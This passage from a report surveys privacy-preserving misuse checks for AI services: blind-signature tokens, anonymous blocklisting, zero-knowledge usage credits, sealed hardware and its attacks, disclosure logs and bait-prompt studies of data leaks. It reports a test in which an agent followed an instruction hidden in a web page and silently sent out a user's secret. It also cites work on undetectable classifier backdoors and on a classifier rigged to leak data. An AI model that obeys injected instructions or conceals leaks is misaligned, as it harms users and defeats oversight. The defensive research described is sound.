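One version uses RSA, a common signature system. The issuer publishes two numbers, N and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. If you raise a number smaller than N to the power e, then to the power d, and take the remainder after division by N, you get the original number back. In a toy example, N is 33, e is 3 and d is 7. The customer wants a signature on the token m = 19.

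1. The customer picks a random number r, here 2, and computes r^e, which is 8. The customer multiplies the token by it and sends the result. 19 times 8 is 152, which leaves 20.
2. The issuer checks that the customer has paid, raises 20 to its secret 7th power and returns the remainder, 26.
3. The customer divides 26 by r and gets 13, which is the issuer's signature on 19.
4. Later, over a connection that doesn't reveal who is calling, the customer shows 19 and 13. Anyone can check that 13 cubed is 2,197, which leaves 19.

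Dividing by r leaves m^d because the issuer computed (m × r^e)^d. Raising r^e to the power d gives back r, so the result equals m^d × r.

Suppose the issuer recorded that Alice sent 20 and Bob sent 5. Token 19 could be Alice's if her r was 2. It could also be Bob's if his r was 29, because 19 times 29 cubed leaves a remainder of 5. For every token and every number the issuer received, exactly one r connects them, and all values of r are equally likely. The issuer therefore cannot tell from these records whose token it is, however much computing power it has.

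Real systems use an N of about 617 digits. They also hash the token before signing so that a customer can't multiply two signed tokens to make a third. The issuer has to keep a list of spent tokens to stop people from using one twice, and it has to use the same key for everyone. It also needs many customers, because if only Alice bought a token today, the issuer can tell that the token that comes back today is hers.

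### Privacy Pass and limits on use

Privacy Pass, the most widely used system of this kind, began as a browser extension that let users of the anonymity network Tor solve fewer puzzles to prove they were human. Apple's devices have used a version of it since 2022, and it became an internet standard in 2024. One version uses RSA blind signatures, and another uses an OPRF, the keyed scrambling that SecureDNA also uses. The paid search engine Kagi adopted Privacy Pass in 2025 so its subscribers can prove they have paid without linking their searches to their accounts. An AI company could do the same for chatbot subscribers.

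An issuer can limit each subscriber to 100 requests a day by giving them 100 tokens a day, each good for one request. Cloudflare's *Policy, privacy and post-quantum* (2025) reports that the company uses Privacy Pass to limit requests from both bots and people.

Newer designs replace the stack of tokens with one credential. With Anonymous Rate-limited Credentials (ARC), a draft standard, the user's device computes a tag for each request from a secret it holds, the website's name and a counter. It also proves that the counter is below the limit. If the limit is 1,000, the device can make only 1,000 different tags for that website, so another request would have to reuse one. The website can reject repeated tags, but because the tags look random, it can't tell which ones come from the same person. Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) hold a balance that the server reduces without learning how much is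 left, which would suit AI services that charge by use.

AI agents have made such limits more urgent for websites. A website that receives abusive requests from an AI company's agents may block all of that company's agents, including, as Cloudflare points out, those of honest people trying to order pizza. If each agent carried its user's credential, the website could limit each user's requests separately.

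None of this excludes an abuser. If token 19 arrives with a request for malware, the provider can refuse the request, but it doesn't know whose subscription to cancel, so the offender can come back with another token.

### Banning a session instead of a person

A provider that can't name an offender can ban the offender's session. BLAC was the first system to do this without a third party that could unmask users. Each user has a secret number, which an identity provider has signed. At every login, the user's device combines the secret with a fresh random number to make a tag, and the provider stores both. If the user breaks a rule during the session, the provider adds the pair to a ban list. From then on, anyone who logs in must prove in zero knowledge, meaning without revealing anything else, that their secret did not produce any tag on the list.

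In the arithmetic modulo 47 from the list-matching example, the tag is the session's random number raised to the power of the user's secret. An offender whose secret is 5 opens a session with the number 8 and leaves the tag 9, so the provider bans the pair (8, 9). A user whose secret is 7 would have left the tag 12, and can prove that their tag for 8 is not 9. The offender can't prove this, because their tag for 8 is 9. The provider never learns that the person who failed to log in today was the offender in last week's session, or who that person is.

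BLAC's proofs grow by 144 bytes per ban. With 4 million bans, a user would have to upload about 576 megabytes at each login, which takes 90 seconds on a 50-megabit connection. *SNARKBlock* (Rosenberg, Maller and Miers, 2021) cuts this to about 130 kilobytes by dividing the list into chunks. For each chunk, the user's device proves once that none of the user's sessions are in it, then stores the proof. At login, the device combines the stored proofs into one short proof that also hides which ones it used. For a list of 134 million bans, the login proof is still smaller than 200 kilobytes. A rented server costing about $10 a day can check at least 35 logins a second against a list of 17 million.

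The remaining cost falls on users, who have to process new bans even when the bans have nothing to do with them. Soler, Dafonte and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Anonymous Blocklisting across Service Providers and its Application to Group Messaging*, timed SNARKBlock at 17.87 seconds for each chunk of 1,024 bans. ALPACA, a later system whose login cost doesn't depend on the length of the list, needed 0.39 seconds for every new ban. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, or about 7,900 a day. At that rate, the daily work for each user would be:

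| System | Data sent at login with 4 million bans | Daily preparation with 7,900 new bans |
|---|---|---|
| BLAC | 576 MB | None |
| SNARKBlock | 130 KB | 2.4 minutes |
| ALPACA | Same for any list length | 51 minutes |
| Soler and colleagues | Grows with the number of lists, not their length | None |

Someone who returned after a month away would need over an hour with SNARKBlock and about 26 hours with ALPACA. A newcomer to a SNARKBlock service with 4 million bans would need about 20 hours. The service could avoid this by letting new users skip bans older than their credential, but that would reveal roughly when they joined. Many of the accounts Anthropic banned may have belonged to people who opened them in bulk, so a service whose credentials were harder to get might have a much shorter ban list.

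Lifting a ban also takes a lot of computation. *ShadowBlock* (2025) criticizes SNARKBlock because removing a single entry forces all remaining users to regenerate proofs. Anthropic overturned 1,700 bans in that half-year, about nine a day. If each was in a different chunk, every user would spend longer updating proofs for the overturned bans than for the new ones.

Soler and colleagues avoid the preparation by giving each user one fixed pseudonym per service, computed from the user's secret and a number belonging to the service. To honor another service's bans, a service asks the user to prove that their pseudonym there is not on its list. The list is stored as the gaps between banned pseudonyms. If 20 and 50 are neighbors on the list, a user whose pseudonym is 37 proves that their pseudonym falls in the gap without revealing the number. Checking 100 services' lists takes about 15 seconds.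 AI companies could use this to enforce one another's bans without exchanging customers' names.

The drawback is that a service can link everything a user does there, though only under a pseudonym. This may help an AI company notice that one user has asked about both software weaknesses and remote access, which BLAC and SNARKBlock would hide. With a fixed pseudonym, the company could keep a counter or a risk score for each user, but it would also build up a long profile, and a single revealing prompt could link that profile to a real person.

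Providers often discover misuse after the session has ended, and some offenses deserve less than a ban. *zk-promises*, by Shih, Rosenberg and colleagues, describes a system in which the user leaves the provider a "callback" with each request. The provider can use it later to lower the user's reputation, suspend them for a week or ban them, without knowing who they are. The user's device must apply any penalties before it can log in again, and proving good standing takes less than a second.

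Counting penalties matters because most flags are wrong when offenses are rare. In the earlier example, a person with three conversations a day gets about 1.1 false flags a year. A rule of three flags in a year would ban roughly one such person in ten, even if none of them did anything wrong. A rule of ten flags would ban almost none of them if the errors were independent, but false flags on a toxicologist's conversations are not independent.

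### Anonymous credits for AI models

The most detailed proposal for AI services is *ZK API Usage Credits*, published in February 2026 by Crapis and Buterin, two members of the Ethereum blockchain community. It would let customers pay once and then send thousands of requests that the provider can't link to them or to one another. The customer puts a deposit into a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain. Each request uses one numbered ticket and reserves the highest price a request could cost. The provider then signs a refund for the unused part. Before each request, the customer proves in zero knowledge that the deposit plus all refunds covers every ticket used so far. With a $100 deposit, a $1 maximum and an average cost of 20 cents, the customer can send about 500 requests.

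To stop people from using a ticket twice, the scheme uses the same straight-line method that divided SecureDNA's key among servers. Suppose the customer's secret key is 7 and the slope for this ticket is 3. A request that hashes to position 1 must include the line's height there, 10. That point alone reveals nothing about the key. If the customer uses the same ticket for a request that hashes to position 2, the provider also gets 13 and can calculate the key, 7, from the two points. Anyone who has the key can claim the deposit.

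The customer puts up a second stake to deter misuse. If a request breaks the provider's rules, the provider can have the contract destroy this stake but can't collect it, so the provider has no financial reason to invent violations. Each destruction appears on the blockchain, so outsiders can see how often the provider does this.

The stake works as a fine, because the offender can pay a new one and continue. With a $50 stake and the same 1.1 false flags a year, a regular user who had done nothing wrong would lose about $55 a year. A criminal group would pay $50 for each attempt the provider caught, which is cheap if the attack is worth thousands of dollars. Crapis and Buterin also don't explain how the contract would find the right deposit. The provider supplies only the request's serial number, which the design makes impossible to trace to a customer. A callback like the one in zk-promises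 might solve this.

Readers found other weaknesses. In a revised version, the customer sent the provider an encrypted refund total that the provider had signed after the previous request. A former engineer at the AI company Hugging Face noticed that the provider could use this total to link each customer's requests into a chain, and Crapis added a step that disguises it each time. The same reader warned that even with perfect cryptography, a provider could group requests by user from measurements such as the length of answers and the time they take. Selling answers in a few fixed sizes would hide most of this, at an estimated extra cost of 20 to 40 percent. Another reader of *ZK API Usage Credits* pointed out that the deposit is a public transaction, so an exchange's customer records may connect it to a named person before the first prompt.

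Services that need no account already offer a simpler kind of anonymity. DuckDuckGo, for example, has let people chat with other companies' models without an account since 2024. It relays their prompts, so the model's maker receives DuckDuckGo's network address instead of the user's. Users have to trust DuckDuckGo, which handles both their addresses and their prompts. The model's maker can't ban one abusive user, so it has to rely on DuckDuckGo to do that or cut off everyone who uses the service.

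### Proving one fact to the AI company

An AI company may need to know something about a customer that payment doesn't show, such as age or nationality. An outside issuer, such as an identity firm or a government office, can examine a passport once and sign a credential. The AI company then receives only a proof that the holder passed the check. Anthropic withdrew its newest models in June 2026 because it couldn't sort users by nationality. For individuals, a proof that the holder was a US national would have been enough. Cryptographers have shown that a device can build such a proof from an ordinary passport in under 150 milliseconds, with no changes by the passport office. Checking who owns a business customer is harder, because passports don't contain that information.

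The European Union's digital identity wallet, scheduled for 2026, will let people prove facts such as their age. According to Cloudflare's survey, the plan as of October 2025 did not prevent tracking, because each proof would contain fixed elements, such as a signature, that two services could compare to recognize the same person. To limit this, the plan relied on short-lived proofs and rules against such collusion. Cryptographers told Cloudflare that anonymous credentials were the right solution, but the EU's list of approved cryptography didn't include the methods these credentials need.

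Personhood credentials, which Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues proposed in 2024, would prove only that the holder is a real person. An issuer would give each person at most one, and the holder would appear under a different pseudonym at each service, so neither the issuer nor the services could link the pseudonyms. The credentials were meant to distinguish people from AI-run accounts, but the limit of one per person would also make an anonymous ban effective.

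### Borrowed, stolen and duplicate credentials

Anonymity makes it easier to resell access. A verified customer can sell blind-signed tokens to a stranger, and the issuer can't trace them back to the seller. Tying the credential to a key locked inside the customer's phone prevents copying, but the customer can still send strangers' prompts from that phone. In Crapis and Buterin's scheme, a buyer who had the key could use it to claim the seller's deposit, but a seller who only forwards prompts avoids that risk.

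A lasting ban is the best deterrent to selling credentials. If each person can get only one credential in their life, a seller loses access when a buyer gets it banned. This is less effective against people who don't expect to need the service, and it also locks out people whose credentials were stolen and misused. Issuers could replace stolen credentials on request, but then a banned user could get a clean one by falsely reporting a theft. Issuers could ask for proof, but the theft of a secret number leaves little evidence.

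Soler and colleagues assume that nobody can get two credentials under different identities. Rosenberg and colleagues let each service choose its issuers, which could require anything from solving a puzzle to showing a passport. A ban is only as strong as the difficulty of getting a new credential, so a puzzle gives almost no protection. Accepting more issuers also weakens a ban. If a service accepts ten issuers that each allow one credential per person but don't compare lists, one person can get ten credentials. Requiring everyone to use a single issuer would shut out people without the right documents and give that issuer great power over who can use AI.

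Issuers also keep their own records. A blind signature stops the issuer from tracing a token after issuing it, but the issuer still knows who asked for one, when, and perhaps for which service. An identity firm that issues credentials for one AI company therefore has a list of that company's customers, and copies of their passports unless it deletes them. Customers can make it harder to infer when they use the service by collecting tokens well in advance, and an issuer whose credentials work at many services learns less about who uses each one.

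Prompts often identify their authors. People paste in their résumés, their employer's source code and emails with their names at the bottom, and software can now compare writing styles across tens of thousands of possible authors. An AI agent that logs in to its user's email reveals the user's name. One participant in the discussion of Crapis and Buterin's proposal concluded that the problem was unsolvable for long-term users. Another replied that hiding who paid and hiding what they wrote are separate problems, and that sealed hardware could handle the second. A provider that adopted anonymous credentials but kept every prompt for 30 days would still have many users' names in its logs.

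### Replacing the credentials before quantum computers arrive

A large quantum computer would break RSA and elliptic curves, but it would not reveal who had used a blind signature in the past. Patton (2026), in *Late binding with PQ privacy*, explains that an attacker with one could forge Privacy Pass tokens but not link old ones to people, because the blinding factor r hides the token regardless of the attacker's computing power. ACT has the same property. ARC doesn't, because a quantum computer could work out which of its tags came from the same credential. A service that saved ARC tags today could do this years later. BLAC's tags, which also hide a secret exponent, have the same weakness. A proposed repair would compute each tag from a random polynomial that hides the secret perfectly up to a fixed number of uses, but the computation grows in proportion to that number.

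Preventing forgery by quantum computers requires new mathematics, and the replacements are larger. An RSA blind signature takes 256 bytes. Cloudflare's experimental replacement, which combined a quantum-resistant signature with a general proof system, took 112 kilobytes and 660 milliseconds. Cloudflare's 2025 survey rated a credential based on lattices (grids of points, also used in the main post-quantum standards) a great contender, with proofs of just under 80 kilobytes. The best lattice proofs have since shrunk to about 47 kilobytes, although *Compact Lattice Anonymous Credentials from Tighter Approximate Range Proofs* (Jeudy and Sanders, 2026) reports that credentials built on well-studied assumptions still perform worse than those built on newer, less tested ones. *Concretely Efficient Blind Signatures* (Baum, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) presents a 6.7-kilobyte blind signature that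 users can show in under 76 milliseconds. It lacks the counters and balances of ARC and ACT, so it could replace today's single-use tokens but not the newer credentials.

These sizes are a bigger problem for websites than for AI companies. A website may have to check a credential before loading a page, but a chatbot already takes seconds to answer, so users would hardly notice an extra half a second and 50 kilobytes per conversation. AI companies may therefore be able to adopt quantum-resistant credentials before the rest of the web.

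They may also have less time than they expected. In December 2026 Cloudflare (2026) moved its deadline for using only quantum-resistant cryptography from 2029 to 2027, citing research that AI had accelerated. Anthropic has published new results on the lattice problems, but Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) explains that the attacks would need quantum computers that don't exist and more time than the galaxy will last.

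## Who has to be trusted, and what happens if they cheat?

With any of these methods, users no longer have to trust an AI company with everything they type, but they do have to trust someone else. That may be the people who write a list of banned items, several organizations that have promised not to pool their data, a chip manufacturer, or the cryptographers who judged a mathematical problem to be hard. Some of these parties could cheat without leaving any evidence.

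### The people who write the rule

Hiding the list from criminals also hides it from everyone else. A government could add a protest poster to a list of abuse images, which was the main fear about Apple's photo plan. A company could add customers who are building a rival product. Either could then search everyone's data for an unannounced purpose without users noticing.

In *Experimental Analyses of the Physical Surveillance Risks in Client-Side Content Scanning*, Hooda, Labunets and colleagues measured how much an abuser could gain from a photo-scanning system. Their attacker is a government that wants to watch a place, such as a building a journalist visits, without installing a camera. The government adds fingerprints to the scanner's hidden list that match photos people are likely to take there, and the scanner then hands those photos over. Changing 0.2 percent of the list, or 2,000 entries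 in a million, gave surveillance rates above 30 percent for the chosen places. The scanner's false positive rate hardly changed, so error statistics would not have exposed the attack. In most settings, fingerprints that caught more altered copies of illegal pictures also helped the attacker.

In *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (2023), Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer designed ways for the public to check a list without seeing its contents. Outside groups, such as child-safety organizations in several countries, can examine the real items and sign the scrambled list, and users can reject a list without those signatures. The list holder can also prove that a particular lawful item is not on it. Users can learn, after a delay, that the system wrongly flagged them.

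In the earlier example, the list holder's secret power was 7 and the scrambled list was 12 and 37. To be able to prove that an item is absent, the list holder also publishes the 7th power of an agreed number when it issues the list. If the agreed number is 4, it publishes 28. When a civil liberties group asks whether a poster that hashes to 2 is on the list, the list holder raises 2 to the 7th power and publishes the result, 34, which anyone can see is not on the scrambled list. It adds a zero-knowledge proof that the same power turns 4 into 28 and 2 into 34, so it cannot have used a different power to produce a harmless answer.

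Such a proof covers only the items someone thought to ask about. It would show that one version of the poster is not on the list, but not necessarily that another version is absent. The list holder also has to refuse questions about suspicious items, because otherwise an abuser could find out which pictures are safe to share. Outside groups can approve entries only on the basis of what they can see, and Hooda and colleagues designed their attack to get past them. In their attack, each added entry comes from an image that looks illegal to a human curator but has the fingerprint of the target place.

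A misuse classifier has no list of entries that someone could sign or ask about, because its rule consists of millions of weights. Outsiders can only test how it behaves. If it flags none of 10,000 randomly chosen articles about trade unions, they can be 95 percent sure that it flags fewer than about 3 in 10,000 such articles. That would rule out a broad political target, but the classifier could still react to one person's name. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a classifier can hide a trigger in it that no efficient test will find.

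Approval by several bodies can still work in a different form. Two organizations that answer to different governments could each train a classifier, and the sealed machine could release a flag only when both classifiers detect misuse. A hidden target in just one classifier would then have no effect. Screening would cost twice as much, but still little compared with running the chatbot. The second classifier would also miss some offenses that the first caught, and those would go unflagged.

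### Servers that must not compare notes

Three schemes protect users only as long as the operators keep their parts separate: SecureDNA's keyservers, the cloud providers' joint sum, and the two servers that each hold half of a hidden prompt. Collusion leaves no evidence for users to find, because the operators can compare files privately without sending users any unusual messages.

Users therefore have to rely on the choice of operators. When Apple and Google gathered statistics from Covid exposure apps, each phone split its numbers between two very different operators, a nonprofit called the Internet Security Research Group and the US National Institutes of Health. A group of servers can also require more of its members to take part in each calculation. That makes collusion harder but breakdowns more likely. Suppose each operator has a 5 percent chance of being corrupt or hacked and is offline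 5 percent of the time:

| Arrangement | Chance that enough operators are corrupt | Share of time the service is down |
|---|---|---|
| One server | 5 percent | 5 percent |
| Two servers, both needed | 0.25 percent | 10 percent |
| Five servers, any three needed | 0.12 percent | 0.12 percent |
| Five servers, all needed | 0.00003 percent | 23 percent |

This explains the appeal of SecureDNA's design, in which any three of five servers are enough. The figures assume that operators fail independently. If all five run the same program, one flaw could compromise all of them, and if all five rent machines from the same cloud company, one dishonest administrator there might be able to do the same. A court with authority over three operators could order them to cooperate. Using operators in different countries with different software would reduce these risks, but each would need its own staff and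 security.

### Anyone who can touch the machine

A trusted execution environment (TEE) replaces trust in the AI company with trust in Intel, AMD or Nvidia, which design the seal and vouch for each chip. Users also have to trust whoever has physical access to the machine. In autumn 2025, three academic teams showed that someone with access to a server could break the seal with cheap equipment. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes the latest attack, which followed in 2026.

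| Attack | Products affected | Access and equipment | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Physical access and a device costing about $50 | Sealed data on Intel, false attestation on AMD |
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX | Physical access and under $1,000 of equipment | The key that signs attestation reports |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Physical access and under $1,000 of equipment | Attestation keys, including on newer DDR5 machines |
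| DDRop (2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the server and a device fitted to its DDR5 memory | The ability to feed the processor out-of-date encrypted data |

After the 2025 attacks, Intel and AMD pointed out that their products do not promise to withstand someone with physical access to the memory, and AMD planned no fix for TEE.fail. That limit is reasonable for a bank that fears hackers, but it is a serious gap when the seal is supposed to keep out the company that owns the server.

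Stealing an attestation key does more damage than reading one machine's memory. With the key, a cheat can make an ordinary, unsealed computer pass customers' checks as a sealed one. TEE.fail used this method to undermine the attestation of Nvidia's confidential mode without breaking the graphics chip. Manufacturers can cancel a stolen key once they know about the theft, and customers can choose to accept only machines that a known data center has registered.

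Customers need to know which machine they are connected to, even when nobody has broken a chip. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on the protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. An attacker can let a customer check a genuine server and then divert the connection to a compromised machine, because the check covers the server's software but not its location. Sardar's team tested seven ways of binding the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the diversion. The flaw affects Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp, among other systems.

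An AI company can reduce the risk of physical tampering by renting its sealed servers from a cloud provider, so that it never has physical access to them. It would then need an accomplice at the provider to tamper with them. The hardware problem becomes one of collusion again, but between two large companies with reputations to lose.

### Bugs, updates and public logs

Attestation identifies the program a machine loaded, but that program may have a flaw. NEAR AI (2026), which sells access to models running in sealed hardware, reported in November that an intruder had used a flaw in SGLang, the open-source software that runs the models, to execute code on one of its servers. The intruder could have watched requests, including those in confidential mode, as the server processed them on 8 November. The intruder also took about 100 users' names and email addresses from an older system.

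Another provider that runs only sealed models, Phala, was apparently among three that the AI marketplace OpenRouter removed the same month. Miller points out that such companies handle at most 0.5 percent of OpenRouter's traffic, so they are overrepresented in this small sample. Sealed hardware did not make these companies safer than their competitors, perhaps because it attracts attackers or because small providers run it badly.

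A dishonest provider could also cheat by installing an update that copies prompts, running it for one customer for an afternoon and then restoring the old version. The usual remedy is a transparency log, a public list of approved software versions that the provider can add to but not edit. Each entry includes a hash that depends on all earlier entries, so removing an old entry changes every later hash. Customers' devices refuse any server whose software is missing from the log, and auditors can examine every version in it.

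Someone still has to read the code. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, plans to publish all the software that serves its models to business customers so that independent auditors can confirm that it doesn't log or export data (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). Forough and colleagues note that attestation is only as useful as the recipient's ability to interpret it. A bank can hire an auditor to do that, but a student has to trust that someone competent has done it.

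### Recording everything that leaves the seal

A log of software versions shows what the provider could do with a prompt, but not what it did. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording each disclosure. It starts from the premise that a sealed AI service can't keep all data inside, because agents use outside services and the provider may need safety signals or fault reports.

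Under their rule, "confine or declare", the service may release something derived from a user's data only after recording its exact contents, its recipient and the reason in a log that the user can read. The rule covers summaries and search queries as well as prompts. Their system, called CORDE, works like this:

1. Before sending anything, the user's software checks the attestation of the AI service and notes the key that identifies its log.
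2. When the service wants to release data, it first submits a declaration to the log, which runs in a separate sealed machine.
3. The log gives the declaration the next number in that user's series and confirms that it has stored it. Without this confirmation, the data stays inside.
4. Later, the user requests the records and includes a new random number. The log signs that number together with the latest position in the series, say 12.
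5. The user's software checks that it has received records 1 to 12, unaltered, under the key it noted in step 1.

If the provider deletes record 9, the user's software finds a gap. If the provider restores an old copy of the log, the check fails because the old copy doesn't contain a signed answer to the new random number. If it keeps two logs and shows the user the cleaner one, the check fails because the key is wrong. The user can't tell deliberate deletion from a crash, but gets an error either way instead of a false assurance.

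Shiina and colleagues demonstrated this with an agent that a user had told to keep a reference number secret. The user then asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a hidden instruction to send the number to another address, and the agent obeyed without mentioning it. The log showed the outgoing request, including the number. A separate agent running on the same model then investigated inside the seal and told the provider that the web page was the cause, without revealing the number.

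Declarations increased the average task time from 153.66 to 154.34 seconds, or 0.44 percent, across 723 tasks from AppWorld, a test in which agents use imitations of services such as Amazon and Spotify. All 13,402 requests that reached the outside services matched a declaration. The percentage increase in time is low partly because the model was slow. Declarations took 0.8 seconds per task, which would be about 5 percent of a 15-second task. One log of three servers handled about 880 declarations a second, enough for roughly 7,300 agents working at once.

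CORDE could expose a slow leak of private data through misuse checks, though it would not prevent one. Shiina and colleagues point out that OpenAI's Private Safety Processing limits what each review releases but not what many reviews release together. With the six-bit signals in the earlier example, 1,100 conversations a year would release up to 6,600 bits about one person. A classifier rigged to encode a private document in those signals could leak about 800 letters of it. With CORDE, the user would have a record of hundreds of strange flags.

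The openness is also a drawback for catching misuse, because an abuser could read the same log and learn which requests triggered a flag. A provider could delay access to safety declarations, as Scheffler and colleagues do with notices of false positives. This would give the provider time to act, but users would take longer to discover improper disclosures. CORDE also relies on the hardware to keep the provider out, so the physical attacks would defeat it too. And someone has to audit the code that decides what counts as a disclosure.

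### Bait in the prompts

Most customers with a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement have none of these mechanisms. Kang (2026), in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference*, observes that such agreements state a policy but give users no evidence that the software enforces it. In 2026 the security company Dragos found a way to test from outside whether providers follow the policy. Its chief research officer, HD Moore, published the results on 19 November in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026), reporting three breached providers, stolen prompts and ignored ZDR settings.

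From July to November, Moore's team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each contained a unique web link and unique working credentials, such as keys to empty accounts at Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Nobody had a legitimate reason to log in with these credentials, so any login showed that someone had read the prompt containing them.

Attackers were stealing data from three hosting companies, none of which knew until Dragos told them. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, reports that the earliest breach dated from mid-July. In the largest, attackers took every request Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, including about 200 AWS keys, and tested some of the keys within hours. The same companies were processing real customers' requests, which the attackers almost certainly copied as well. In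 the other two breaches, the stolen requests included some marked for zero data retention (ZDR), a privacy flag that Moore wrote doesn't help when the attacker is already inside.

Other leaks involved no break-in. Many prompts pass through several companies on the way to a model. Dragos traced about 2,000 such routes, and several hundred ran through a system nobody could identify (McDaniel 2026, *Dragos Canary Study*). Some routes led to online marketplaces where the cheapest seller gets the request. Sellers there could open their logs and read the prompts. The ones Dragos traced appeared to be individuals using home internet connections who tried the bait logins one by one.

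Some systems opened the links without using the keys. One Chinese AI laboratory, which Dragos did not name, took links from more than half of the prompts Dragos sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked ZDR or "no data collection". A few days later MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, responded to OpenRouter's findings. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of the affair, reports MiniMax's explanation that its security monitoring had copied links from some forwarded requests, including some marked ZDR, into a log and opened some of the links automatically. MiniMax has since switched the mechanism off on the affected routes and deleted the links. If its explanation is right, a security check created records that ZDR was meant to prevent.

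OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers and withdrawn ZDR status from 125 endpoints, its entry points to particular models at particular providers. It took some of these steps as a precaution. OpenRouter is also adapting the bait method to repeat the tests regularly, and will require validation before restoring ZDR status. It had not named the three providers by 1 December, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026).

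Repeated bait tests could be a strong, inexpensive deterrent. If thieves copied 1 percent of a provider's traffic and tried every key they found, 500 prompts containing bait keys would have a 99 percent chance of catching them. The tests can prove that someone broke a promise, but a provider that secretly stores prompts and never uses the bait would pass every time, so passing doesn't prove that a provider kept its promise.

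Customers can lower the risk by sending prompts directly to the company that runs the model, though even some large US providers opened links again after the request had ended. Customers can also run an open model themselves. The cheapest complete machine Dragos lists costs $6,950. For most teams, Dragos considers self-hosting sensible only for their most sensitive work.

### If the mathematics fails

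Users of private matching also have to trust that certain calculations are infeasible. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) names no algorithms and withholds the methods. Both companies told the US government first. They say the public faces no immediate threat and the newer US post-quantum standards are unaffected, but both now plan to switch to those standards earlier, in the first half of 2027.

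Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is new and valid, and that it concerns algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The Financial Times reported that the discovery does not break RSA-2048, a common standard in online finance. The public doesn't know which algorithms are weak, how much computing an attack would take, or whether anyone else has made the same discovery.

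The effect on misuse checks would depend on the algorithm. The simplest private matching protocol, which uses secret exponents, and many OPRFs rely on elliptic curves. If elliptic-curve cryptography were broken, a list holder could identify customers from old messages it had saved, just as it could with a quantum computer. The provider couldn't prevent this by deleting its own copy of the messages, because the list holder may have kept one. Switching protocols would protect only later comparisons.

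Some of the other methods would hold up better. Blind signatures would still hide who had used them in the past. Secret-shared addition also hides the inputs without any unproven assumption, by splitting them into random parts. But the servers usually send those parts over ordinary encrypted connections, so an eavesdropper who recorded all the traffic and could decrypt it could add the parts together and recover the inputs. Homomorphic encryption relies on lattices, as do the main post-quantum standards.

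Sealed hardware may be the hardest to repair. Intel's and AMD's processors sign their attestation reports with elliptic curve signatures, so someone who could forge these signatures could imitate a sealed machine without physical access to a chip. AI companies can replace the cryptography in their own software, but they would have to wait for the manufacturers to change the chips' signatures.

### Whether private checks lead to more checks

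Private checks may expand surveillance by making it easier to accept, even if nobody cheats. Yew, Qin and Venkatasubramanian (2024) make this argument in *You Still See Me*, assuming that the techniques work exactly as promised. Companies can use private matching, homomorphic encryption and similar methods to extract new information from personal data while presenting the result as privacy protection. Yew and colleagues cite a deal in which Google and Mastercard used secure multi-party computation to combine data about their users. Joining such data can link a person who saw an advertisement to a later purchase, although neither company shows the other its records.

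They add that the computing is expensive, so large organizations benefit most, and that the results of an analysis can harm people even if nobody reads their data. For misuse checks, the worry would be that a provider starts by checking for biological weapons, points out that innocent users lose nothing, and then adds checks for copyright infringement or criticism of a government. Each step would be easier to defend than reading everyone's messages.

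The usual reply, which Bryan Ford used to defend the encrypted phone-record search, is that the alternative is full logging. This argument is strongest where logging already happens. A sealed check that kept only confirmed flags would be a clear gain for the ordinary API customer whose prompts a provider now stores for 30 days. The argument is weaker where there was no check or log before, as with Apple's photo plan or businesses that used AI models under plain zero data retention (ZDR).

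Yew and colleagues don't reject the techniques altogether. They describe two studies that used secure computation, one to measure wage gaps in Boston and the other to measure working conditions at 54 museums. In both, the organizers announced in advance which data they would use and what they would calculate, and the participants chose to contribute. An AI company could meet the first condition by publishing its categories of misuse. It could not let users opt out, because people misusing the AI would do so.

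Sealed hardware could at least make it visible when a provider adds a category. If the software that limits outgoing signals allowed only 16 published categories, adding a seventeenth would change its fingerprint, and anyone checking the attestation would notice. The provider could still change what the classifier counts as "weapons" without adding a category. That would change the classifier's fingerprint, but people checking it could not tell from the fingerprint what was different.

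## Would a check that keeps no records satisfy the law?

A company that kept nothing about legitimate users' prompts would break few laws. In the United States and the EU, most record-keeping duties concern customers' identities, the company's own conduct, or material it already knows to be illegal. Privacy law also requires companies to delete data they don't need. The harder legal questions are whether checking everyone counts as a search and what happens when a banned user or an investigator later needs the deleted evidence.

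### What companies have to keep

| Rule | Who is bound | What they must keep or report | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export regulations | Exporters and others in a covered transaction | Records of the transaction | 5 years |
| US sanctions regulations | Anyone in a covered transaction | Records of the transaction | 10 years, since March 2025 |
| US bank identification rules | Banks | Customers' identifying details | 5 years after the account closes |
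| EU AI Act | Makers and users of high-risk systems | Automatic logs under their control | At least 6 months |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of such models | Report of a critical safety incident | Within 72 hours |
| US law on child abuse material | Online providers | Contents of each report they make | 1 year |

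The export, sanctions and banking rules cover honest customers too, so private matching can't remove those requirements. An exporter that destroyed a buyer's ownership documents after each check would have little evidence of what it had known if the government later asked. A signed statement from a specialist firm would be smaller and safer to store, but weaker as evidence.

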